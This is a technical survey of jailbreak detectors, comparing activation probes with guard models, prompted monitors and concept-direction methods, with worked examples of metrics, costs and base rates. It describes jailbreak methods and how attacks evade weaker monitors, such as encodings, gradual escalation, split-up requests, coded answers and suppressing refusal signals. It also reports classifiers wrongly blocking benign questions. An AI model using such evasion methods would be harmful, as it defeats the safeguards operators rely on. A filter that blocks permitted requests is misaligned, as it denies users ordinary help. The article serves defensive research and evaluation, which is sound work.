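# Detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal activations, compared with guard models, prompted monitors and simple probes, 2024 to 2026

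## What jailbreak detectors read and how they are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware or instructions for making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak detector is a classifier that runs alongside the model and flags such exchanges so that the operator can block them. Some detectors run a second language model over the text of the conversation. Others take as input the activations of the protected model (the model that answers the user), which are the vectors of numbers it computes to produce its answer. Because the model computes these anyway, reading them adds almost no computation. It is less clear whether reading activations also catches more jailbreaks than reading the text, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures detection.

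### Why refusal training leaves a gap

Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a jailbreak exploits the tension between the two. Kumari, in the newspaper primer *Explained*, lists common methods: asking the model to play a character without restrictions, writing the request in code or odd spellings, filling the context with invented examples of an assistant that complies, and adding strings of characters that disrupt the safety training. In Crescendo, a technique Microsoft described in 2024, the attacker starts with ordinary questions and moves step by step towards the harmful one, with no need for such disguises. Microsoft reported that this could take fewer than ten exchanges.

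More refusal training helps, but nobody has yet made it reliable against a determined attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for building detectors at Google DeepMind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has the broadest test record, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they had tested. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. Scores on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness among models in a public attack competition.

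The effort needed to jailbreak a system did change. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. On one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse; on the other, the expert needed over 7 hours and a new attack. AISI links this progress to added layers of defence, including real-time monitoring, but also to better safety training and faster repair of known holes, so the detector's share of the gain is unknown. The much newer figures in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also compare whole products with all their safeguards switched on, so they don't isolate the detector's share either. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran an automated attack toolkit against four frontier models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests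 in a domain. Grok 4.5 broke in every domain for $58. The toolkit found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

Still, a detector should make attacks harder, because the same words must now get the model to comply and keep the detector's score low. The disguise this requires can also make the model's answer worse. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two attacks that scatter a request over several segments and garble the output to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Both drops are large, but the difference between them suggests that an attacker who keeps looking will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

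### Prompt, response or whole exchange

Detectors differ in which parts of the conversation they check. A prompt classifier checks the user's input and can stop an attack before the model responds. A response classifier checks only the model's output. An exchange classifier checks the prompt and response together.

Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that show why a detector needs to read the prompt and response together. In a reconstruction attack, the user pastes in a codebase in which several harmless-looking functions each return a fragment of a question, then asks the model to assemble the fragments and answer. No single part of the prompt looks dangerous. In an obfuscation attack, the user sets up a code and the model replies in it. In their example, a riddle uses poetic phrases to stand for hydrochloric acid and its ingredients, so the response reads like verse to anyone who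 has not seen the prompt. An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the response. It scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring as the response grows, so the operator can cut the answer off partway through.

Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and response together, took about 50% more compute to run than the separate prompt and response classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to judge the output. Differences in what detectors read also make error rates hard to compare between papers. Kramár and colleagues score only prompts, while Cunningham and colleagues score exchanges. The two teams also study different threats, the first cyberattacks and the second chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

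### Text or activations

A detector that reads text needs a language model of its own. A guard model is fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. A prompted monitor is a general model that is asked whether a conversation is harmful, with no further training. Either way, the operator must run a second model on every token, and that model is usually smaller than the protected one. AISI points out that this is a weakness because an attacker can converse with a strong model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not understand.

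Perhaps the best argument for reading activations instead is that if the protected model understands a coded request well enough to answer it, the decoded meaning is presumably somewhere in its internal computation. But a simple classifier may not be able to find that meaning, and it may look different for a new kind of attack than for the attacks in the training data.

A transformer, the architecture behind these language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector whose fixed length $d$ is called the model's width. The vector passes through a stack of $L$ layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, a small neural network processes the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector. After layer $\ell$, token number $t$ has an activation vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$, so a text of $T$ tokens yields $L \times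 T$ such vectors. In the models covered here, attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so $h_t^{(\ell)}$ doesn't depend on anything after token $t$. A detector can therefore score a response while the model is still writing it.

A probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. The simplest is the linear probe:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

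Here $h$ is an activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each entry of $h$ by its weight and adds up the results. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far $h$ lies along it. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the logit, $w \cdot h + b$, into a value between 0 and 1. Logits of −4, 0 and 4 become 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

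To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the protected model, record the activations, and leave the model itself unchanged. They then adjust $w$ and $b$ to make the average cross-entropy loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. A probe that outputs 0.98 for a harmful example incurs a loss of 0.02. The same output for a harmless example incurs a loss of 3.9, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

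Papers also differ in which layers they read and how they combine token scores into one score for the text. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer from the middle of the model, while Cunningham and colleagues join the vectors from all layers into one long vector $h$. The simplest way to combine token scores is to average them. But if 50 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt get a logit of 6 and the rest get −2, the average is −1.92, and the probe passes the prompt as harmless. Taking the maximum would catch this prompt, but a single spike in a long, harmless document can then cause a false positive.

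### What a probe costs per token

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to show how much less compute a probe needs than a separate classifier. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each entry of $h$, so a probe on all layers needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. They list Gemma 3 27B as having 46 layers ($L$) and a width of 4,096 ($d$), so the probe needs about 377,000 operations. A classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. By these figures, the classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

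The layer count and width are wrong, however. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which works from Google's open-source code for the Gemma 3 family, gives 62 layers and a width of 5,376 for the 27B model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not state either number in its main text, but it lists 1,416 million embedding parameters for this model and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Each token has one embedding vector of length $d$, so dividing the first figure by the second gives a width near 5,400. The corrected cost is $2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376$, or about 667,000 operations per token, and the ratio drops to about 12,000.

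The correction makes no practical difference. Gemma 3 27B uses roughly 54 billion operations per token, by the same rule of two per parameter. The probe adds about a thousandth of one percent to that, and the 4-billion-parameter classifier adds about 15%. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the protected model could double the total compute. These figures leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so they slightly understate the classifier's compute. Many systems run a compute-heavy classifier only on traffic that a lighter one flags as suspicious, so the per-token ratio overstates the saving against a well-designed cascade.

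The figures above cover running the probe, not training it. Training on long texts requires moving all their activations through memory, and Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on long prompts raised their training costs more than tenfold. Only a party that runs the protected model can access its activations.

### Flags, misses and the base rate

Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which to flag an input. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In its July 2026 account of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic says they have a wide "safety margin", so they block some requests that it considers benign in order to let fewer dangerous ones through.

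The rarer attacks are, the lower a detector's false-positive rate has to be. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags even a small share of the 999,900 harmless requests, it could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
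|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 blocked users would have done nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never flags anything is right about 99.99% of all requests, compared with about 99.0% for the detector in the top row.

A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless inputs used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, raise the rate. For example, a defender who asks how a piece of ransomware spreads uses much the same words as an attacker. Kramár and colleagues therefore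 report false-positive rates on four kinds of harmless input, including hard negatives, and miss rates on five kinds of attack. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on separate validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary short prompts.

### Single-number scores

Academic papers more often report one number per detector, commonly the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones no operator would tolerate.

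Two invented detectors show how much that can hide. Detector A scores 1% of harmless inputs above every harmful one and otherwise separates the classes perfectly. Detector B scores 98% of harmful inputs above every harmless one and cannot tell the remaining 2% from harmless text. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A catches nothing and B catches 98%. (Some of Anthropic's comparisons use a log-space AUROC, which gives low false-positive rates more weight.)

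The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags. Papers often compute it at a default threshold, typically a probability of 0.5, on a benchmark with similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples. On 1,000 of each, a detector that catches 900 attacks has an F1 of 0.942 at a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.947 at 0.1%. On the traffic in the table above, the same two settings give F1 scores of 0.018 and 0.15. So an operator can learn little from a benchmark F1 about how many users the detector would wrongly block, and nothing about how it would do at a stricter threshold. A detector that outputs only yes or no, like the prompted monitors of Kramár and colleagues, has no threshold to adjust. To compare a probe with such a detector fairly, researchers have to set the probe's threshold so that both have the same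 false-positive rate.

Attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain harmful help without being blocked, is closer to what an operator cares about, but it measures the detector and the protected model together. If the model refuses 80% of attacks and the detector misses half of the rest, the attack success rate is only 10%, even though the detector misses 50% of the attacks that matter. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the detector separately. They take about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, people Anthropic engaged to attack its systems, and filter out refusals. They then set every detector to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat and count an attack as stopped if the detector flags it at any point in the response. They acknowledge that counting this way may understate the true attack success rate, presumably because a user could read something useful before the flag.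 The attacks were also collected in advance, so an adaptive attack, one developed against the detector being tested, could succeed more often.

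## Guard models, prompted monitors and other text-based baselines

Papers that report better detection from activations usually compare their results with those of detectors that use only text. These baselines range from simple statistical filters to language models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples, so a probe that outperforms one baseline may well underperform another.

One older and very cheap filter uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

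$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, lists two filters that treat an input as a jailbreak when its perplexity exceeds a threshold. Such filters detect attacks that append strings of random-looking characters. They do little against a role-play written in ordinary prose, and they can flag harmless text in a rare language because its perplexity can be high.

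### Open guard models

Four open guard models differ in their training data, their size and what they detect. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first guard model. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added jailbreaks to the training data. *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents Google's guard model in three sizes. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which is far smaller than the others and detects only the wording of jailbreaks.

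| Guard model | Base model and size | Training data | What it judges | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 10,500 prompt-response pairs with human labels | Prompt or response, six harm categories | "safe" or "unsafe", plus category codes |
| WildGuard | Mistral, 7 billion | 86,759 items, largely synthetic | Prompt, response and refusal, 13 risk categories | Three yes-or-no labels |
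| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2, 2, 9 or 27 billion | 10,500 examples, mostly synthetic, with human labels | Prompt or response, one of six harm types at a time | "Yes" or "No", converted to a probability |
| Prompt Guard 2 | DeBERTa, 22 or 86 million | Attacks and harmless inputs | Explicit jailbreak techniques in the input | A score |

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard's dataset from the opening prompts in an Anthropic collection of conversations about harm. Another Llama model wrote the responses, some helpful and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled both the prompts and the responses. The guard model receives the conversation, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It then generates "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word serves as a score, so the operator can choose a threshold.

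The categories are part of the input, so an operator can also change them without retraining. To make the model follow the list, the team removed every violated category from some training prompts and changed the label to "safe". The same request for drugs is therefore unsafe only when the list includes a category it violates.

Llama Guard has two gaps that matter for comparisons with probes. Its weapons category covers chemical and biological weapons as well as guns, but only 166 of the 13,997 labelled prompts fall into it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) also notes that the training data contains no jailbreak attacks. Harmful prompts could get past Llama Guard when written in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), a simple substitution cipher or Zulu.

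WildGuard, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, addresses the second gap. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations, then rewrote both harmful and harmless requests using two to seven of these tactics each. They included harmless requests because a classifier could otherwise learn to treat every role-play as an attack.

WildGuard had an F1 score of 85.5% on the adversarial prompts in Rao and colleagues' test set, compared with 32.6% for Llama Guard and 46.1% for Llama Guard 2. When trained without synthetic adversarial examples, WildGuard still scored 77.1%, so those examples explain only a small part of its lead. Another likely reason is that the test set was generated in the same way as much of the training data and used the same definitions of harm. Rao and colleagues warn that guard models built on other definitions may score lower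 on it.

ShieldGemma's input contains one written policy, such as the rule against hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. With the settings that Google used in its tests, the score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for each answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. To get an overall verdict, the operator asks about each policy in turn and takes the highest score. The extra parameters bought little accuracy. On Google's own test prompts, the best F1 scores were 0.825, 0.828 and 0.830 from the smallest model to the largest, even though the largest needs more than ten times as much compute as the smallest. (The 2025 follow-up, *ShieldGemma 2*, moderates images, so it is no baseline for text.)

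Prompt Guard has a different purpose from the other three. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version, which detected direct jailbreaks and instructions hidden in third-party text, such as a web page that the model reads. Version 2 detects only explicit techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and does not check whether the underlying request is harmful. It could let through a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe, which contains no such technique. A test that mixes direct requests with jailbreaks and counts every miss therefore penalises Prompt Guard 2 for missing requests it was not designed to detect.

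Chennabasappa and colleagues also report a case where AUROC is misleading. On their private English benchmark, the original Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the 86-million-parameter version 2 had 0.98. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, version 2 caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for the original.

### Prompted monitors

To set up a prompted monitor, the operator writes instructions with a slot for the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for a monitor that looks for chemical weapons content. The monitor must check whether any part of the conversation requests or provides information useful for causing widespread chemical harm, or tries to teach the assistant a cipher. It must also watch for disguises, such as a cake recipe that stands for mustard gas, and flag anything completely unintelligible.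 The operator starts the monitor's answer with "The dialog was", so that the next word gives the verdict, and the probability of that word can serve as the score.

Two common ways to improve a prompted monitor are to let it reason before it answers and to include labelled examples in its instructions. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, reasoning added about 230 to 250 generated tokens per check. More examples improved detection, but each one makes the input longer.

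In tests by Rao and colleagues, GPT-4 with the best of several prompts reached an F1 score of 81.6% on their adversarial prompts, higher than every open guard model except WildGuard. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped fewer jailbreaks than classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more. But the classifiers had been trained on a large dataset written to the same definition of harm as the test, while the prompted monitors had only the instructions and, in one version, 32 examples.

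The protected model can also act as its own monitor. In the Anthropic post *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append a question about biological weapons to the user's prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to the answer "harmful". The model has already processed the prompt, so most of the added computation is for the question. The method is a useful baseline for a probe because both use the same model but obtain the verdict from it in different ways.

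### The original Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, are guard models that target a narrow category of harm. Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It permits ordinary chemistry and harmful requests from other fields, such as running a phishing scam or building a bomb, so this classifier should label a bomb request "harmless".

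Next, a model without safety training writes requests and responses for every category on both lists. A prompted model removes any refusals. The team then expands the data by translating it, paraphrasing it, wrapping it in known jailbreaks and combining these changes. They also add harmless material from contractors. Adding the examples written from the permitted list improved detection by more than 40%.

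The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to produce the right next word when given the prompt inside the template described above. It works best when training starts from a model without chat or safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model a standard of harm that conflicts with the constitution, for example that every discussion of explosives is dangerous.

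The output classifier reads only the response and scores it at every token. The team adds a linear layer to a second language model and fine-tunes the whole. At token $t$, the layer gives a logit $z_t$, from which the classifier computes

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Training pushes every $p_t$ towards the label of the complete response. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, shifting the loss from each token's separate score to the highest score so far. Using separate scores at first keeps training stable. Using the highest score later matches how the classifier is deployed, where an operator cannot undo the decision to stop a response. A second loss term preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

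The output classifier's last step is the same as a linear probe's, but the activations come from a separate model fine-tuned for the task.

A coded answer can look harmless without the prompt, so the team trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier.

Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks, including kinds absent from the training data, from 86% with the model's safety training alone to less than 5%.

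Anthropic reported that its chemical-weapons system raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and had an inference overhead of 23.7%. The system that outside testers attacked was an earlier prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which refused about 44% of traffic. The improved method refused about 1.74% when used with the prototype's broader constitution.

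The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The classifiers affected chemistry questions more than the average. They flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, and in WildChat they blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related queries in addition to those the model itself refused.

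The 23.7% overhead is a ratio of prices, which Sharma and colleagues calculated by multiplying average token counts from 1,000 real conversations by Anthropic's public prices for the models involved. It therefore measures compute only to the extent that prices reflect it. The conversations averaged 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 response tokens, so about 97% of what the two classifiers read was prompt text. A service whose users write short prompts would probably have a lower overhead, because generating a token with the protected model costs more than reading one with a classifier.

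### How the choice of baseline changes the result

An off-the-shelf guard model applies its own definition of harm, which may differ from the test set's. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of flags are correct and what share of harmful inputs the detector catches. Llama Guard scored higher on Meta's test prompts (0.945 to 0.764), while OpenAI's service scored higher on OpenAI's test set (0.856 to 0.837). When the team changed only Llama Guard's instructions, adding OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each, its score on OpenAI's test set rose to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's service.

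Scores can differ greatly on a single category. On Meta's weapons prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.798 and OpenAI's service, which had no category for weapons, scored 0.035. A probe trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another has a similar advantage over any guard model that has never seen that dataset, because the probe's training examples reflect the annotators' labeling criteria.

Some baselines fail because of their output format. When Inan and colleagues asked the original Llama 2 7B to classify prompts without fine-tuning, its answers were malformed, and they recorded a score of zero. That score is weak evidence of how much information about harm the model's activations contain. A probe on the same model doesn't have to write an answer, so it cannot fail in this way.

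The choice of threshold can affect a comparison just as much. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* compares a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with the same model used as a prompted monitor. At the lower of two thresholds, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and the monitor caught 60.0%, but the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless inputs, compared with 4.4% for the monitor. At the higher threshold, the probe's false-positive rate fell to 3.7%, and it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, about the same as the monitor. Zenity Labs concludes that prompting the model is worse than reading its activations in every category of attack, but the monitor caught a larger share of direct harmful requests than the probe did at either threshold.

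A commercial service is an even less stable baseline, because its operator can change the threshold at any time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters flagged the question "What is protein?" and passed the user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

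### What a fair baseline needs

To find out whether activations add anything, researchers should train the text classifier on the same examples as the probe. A guard model fine-tuned this way is a much stronger baseline than the downloaded version. This is feasible with open guard models and may not take much data. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training set of ToxicChat, a public benchmark of real user prompts, to do about as well as Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

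The probe and the guard model also need the same labels, because people disagree about what is harmful. Three annotators judged each of WildGuard's test prompts, and their agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that follows a slightly different policy from the labels loses points on the disputed cases even if it misses no clear attack. If one language model labelled both the training and the test data, a probe may also score higher because it has learned that model's labelling patterns, which a guard model has had no chance to learn.

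Third, the detectors must be compared at the same false-positive rate, measured on the same harmless inputs and low enough for real use. Finally, the comparison must include how much compute each detector uses. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers consistently caught more jailbreaks with the same training data and false-positive limits. A probe that beats a tiny classifier may therefore lose to a bigger one, and whether the bigger one is worth the extra compute depends on how many more jailbreaks it catches.

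The design of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues nearly meets all four conditions. They trained probes and a range of Claude classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. Four of the classifiers were smaller than the protected model and used roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of its compute. They compared all detectors over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

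The upper end of that range is far above what most operators would accept. The compute figures for the probes are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models secret. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller classifiers might have improved with longer training, which would narrow any lead the probes had over them.

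## Detectors built on directions, layers and trajectories in hidden states

Training an ordinary probe finds whatever direction separates the labelled examples, so nobody needs to know in advance what a jailbreak looks like inside the model. Other detectors are built on a hypothesis about what it looks like. If the hypothesis holds for every kind of jailbreak, the detector should catch new attacks even when it has been given few examples of attacks, or none.

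### From one direction to two

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. A simple way to find such a direction is to average the activations of prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for harmless prompts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

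The cosine similarity is 1 if a new activation vector $h$ points the same way as $v$, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

HiddenDetect, from 2025, compares the activation of the prompt's last token with a vector that stands for refusals such as "Sorry", and flags the prompt if the similarity is high enough (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*). Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Intermediate Layers Know* that adversarial prompts can suppress the refusal direction. A detector that relies on signs of refusal may therefore find the weakest signal in successful jailbreaks, because the model doesn't refuse them. When Zhang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on ten kinds of attack, its average AUROC was 0.895 on Vicuna 7B but only 0.584 on Llama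 3 8B.

JBShield (USENIX Security 2025) looks for two directions, one for a "toxic" concept and one for a "jailbreak" concept, and flags a prompt only if both concepts are active. A plain harmful request should match only the toxic direction, and a harmless role-play might match only the jailbreak direction. Requiring both can greatly reduce false alarms. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless prompts, requiring both to flag a prompt catches 81% of attacks and flags 0.25% of harmless prompts. Real concept detectors are unlikely to be independent, so false alarms would probably fall by less.

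JBShield needs examples of jailbreaks to find the jailbreak direction. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) set its direction and threshold using only harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested it on jailbreaks. Its average accuracy was between 49% and 51% on three models, with F1 scores of 2% to 8%, which means it flagged almost nothing. This is weak evidence about JBShield used as designed, but it shows how much the method depends on examples of attacks. Zhang and colleagues left JBShield out of their comparison because it needs those examples.

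GAVEL extends the two-concept test to rules over a larger set of activation-based concept detectors. A rule could, for example, flag a conversation only when detectors for explosives and for evading the police are both active. An operator can read and edit such a rule, unlike a probe's weights, but the rule is only as reliable as its detectors.

Hidden state filtering (HSF), also published in 2025, is described by Zhang and colleagues as joining the activations of the last few tokens at the model's final layer into one long vector, which it passes to a small neural network with a sigmoid output. It uses no named concepts and is close to an ordinary probe, and trained probes such as SIREN develop the same approach. HSF assumes only that the last tokens at the last layer contain enough information. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its average AUROC ranged from 0.631 on Llama 3 8B to 0.808 on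 Mistral 7B. They list HSF among the methods that need jailbreaks for training, but their comparison was mainly meant for detectors that need none, so HSF may not have had the data it was designed for.

### Finding the request under the disguise

Lin and colleagues built Alert to detect jailbreaks without training on any jailbreaks. They trained it on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested it on other harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. They hypothesised that a harmful request leaves a recognisable trace in the activations even when disguised.

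Alert first narrows down where to look. Lin and colleagues compared the activations of harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts at every layer of Llama 3 8B and found the largest differences at the third and fourth layers, so Alert uses the fourth. Within that layer, it takes two intermediate vectors from the small neural network that follows the attention step. That network multiplies them entry by entry:

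$$m = c \odot g, \qquad c = W_c\,x, \qquad g = \phi(W_g\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the network's input, $W_c$ and $W_g$ are weight matrices and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Lin and colleagues call $c$ the context features and $g$ the gating features. They found that the entries that respond to harmful content in $c$ mostly differ from those that do in $g$, with about as much overlap as expected by chance. Multiplying the two therefore tends to combine a strong response with an ordinary one, which blurs the signal before it reaches the hidden state.

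Alert then combines the tokens into one vector, giving less weight to tokens that look unlike ordinary text. The weight of token $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{-\|u_t - \mu\|}}{\sum_s e^{-\|u_s - \mu\|}}$$

where $u_t$ is the token's context or gating vector and $\mu$ is the average vector of the training prompts. (Alert computes this once with the average for harmless prompts and once with the average for harmful ones, and uses the mean of the two weights.) A token at a distance of 3 from $\mu$ gets only about 14% of the weight of a token at a distance of 1. The odd strings and nonsense in a jailbreak template should therefore count for little and the request itself for more. Finally, two small neural networks, one for each kind of vector, classify the prompt, and Alert averages their outputs.

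Lin and colleagues tested Alert on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used harmful requests from the AdvBench, XSTest and StrongREJECT benchmarks, along with three attacks. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack search automatically for wording that gets the model to comply, and CodeChameleon hides the request in a programming task.

| Protected model | Alert, average accuracy | Best baseline, average accuracy |
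|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 75.8% (FJD) |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0% | 79.5% (Gradient Cuff) |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 55.6% (FJD) |

FJD uses the model's output probabilities after adding an instruction to the prompt, and Gradient Cuff needs the model to generate several responses to each prompt. Self-Examination, a prompted monitor, is the only baseline that judges the text. On Llama 3 it had an average accuracy of 52% and an F1 of 68%, close to what a detector gets by flagging everything. Alert's lead over these baselines is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a competent text classifier.

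The harmless prompts in this test are better than most because Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 write one to match the sentence structure of each harmful request, such as "how to create a chair" for "how to create a bomb". But none of these harmless prompts uses a jailbreak template, unlike some in WildGuard's training data, so the test can't show whether Alert would flag a harmless request inside such a template.

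Lin and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no false-positive rate, though one can work it out for XSTest on Llama 3. JBShield flagged nothing there and had an accuracy of 49.37%, which fits a test set of 80 jailbreaks and 78 harmless prompts. Alert scored 96.20% accuracy and 96.38% F1 on all three attacks. These scores imply that it caught all 80 jailbreaks and flagged 6 of the 78 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of nearly 8% on prompts deliberately close to harmful ones. A sample of 78 harmless prompts is too small to show whether a stricter threshold would bring the rate near 0.1%.

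The claim that Alert works without attack examples also needs a qualification. Its classifiers were not trained on any jailbreaks, but Lin and colleagues used prompts from AutoDAN, one of the three attacks in the test, when they compared the layers. This probably matters little, because Alert did at least as well on the other two attacks.

### Changes from token to token

Nikolenko and colleagues look for jailbreaks in how the model's uncertainty about the next word changes over the course of the prompt. To measure uncertainty at a middle layer, they use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation vector too early. With $W_U$ as the matrix that turns a vector into one score per vocabulary entry, the uncertainty at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is the entropy

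$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\, h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The entropy is 0 if one next token is certain and highest if all are equally likely.

The method then summarises the trend in the sequence of entropies. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises from the earlier token to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. Monotonicity is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Suppose four tokens have entropies of 6, 4, 5 and 2. Of the six pairs, one rises and five fall, so $\tau$ is −0.67. Two of the three steps go down, so the downward monotonicity is 0.67. The method trains no classifier, but it still needs data to determine whether entropy typically rises or falls for harmful prompts,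 which differs between models. Entropy tends to fall for harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and to rise in Gemma 7B.

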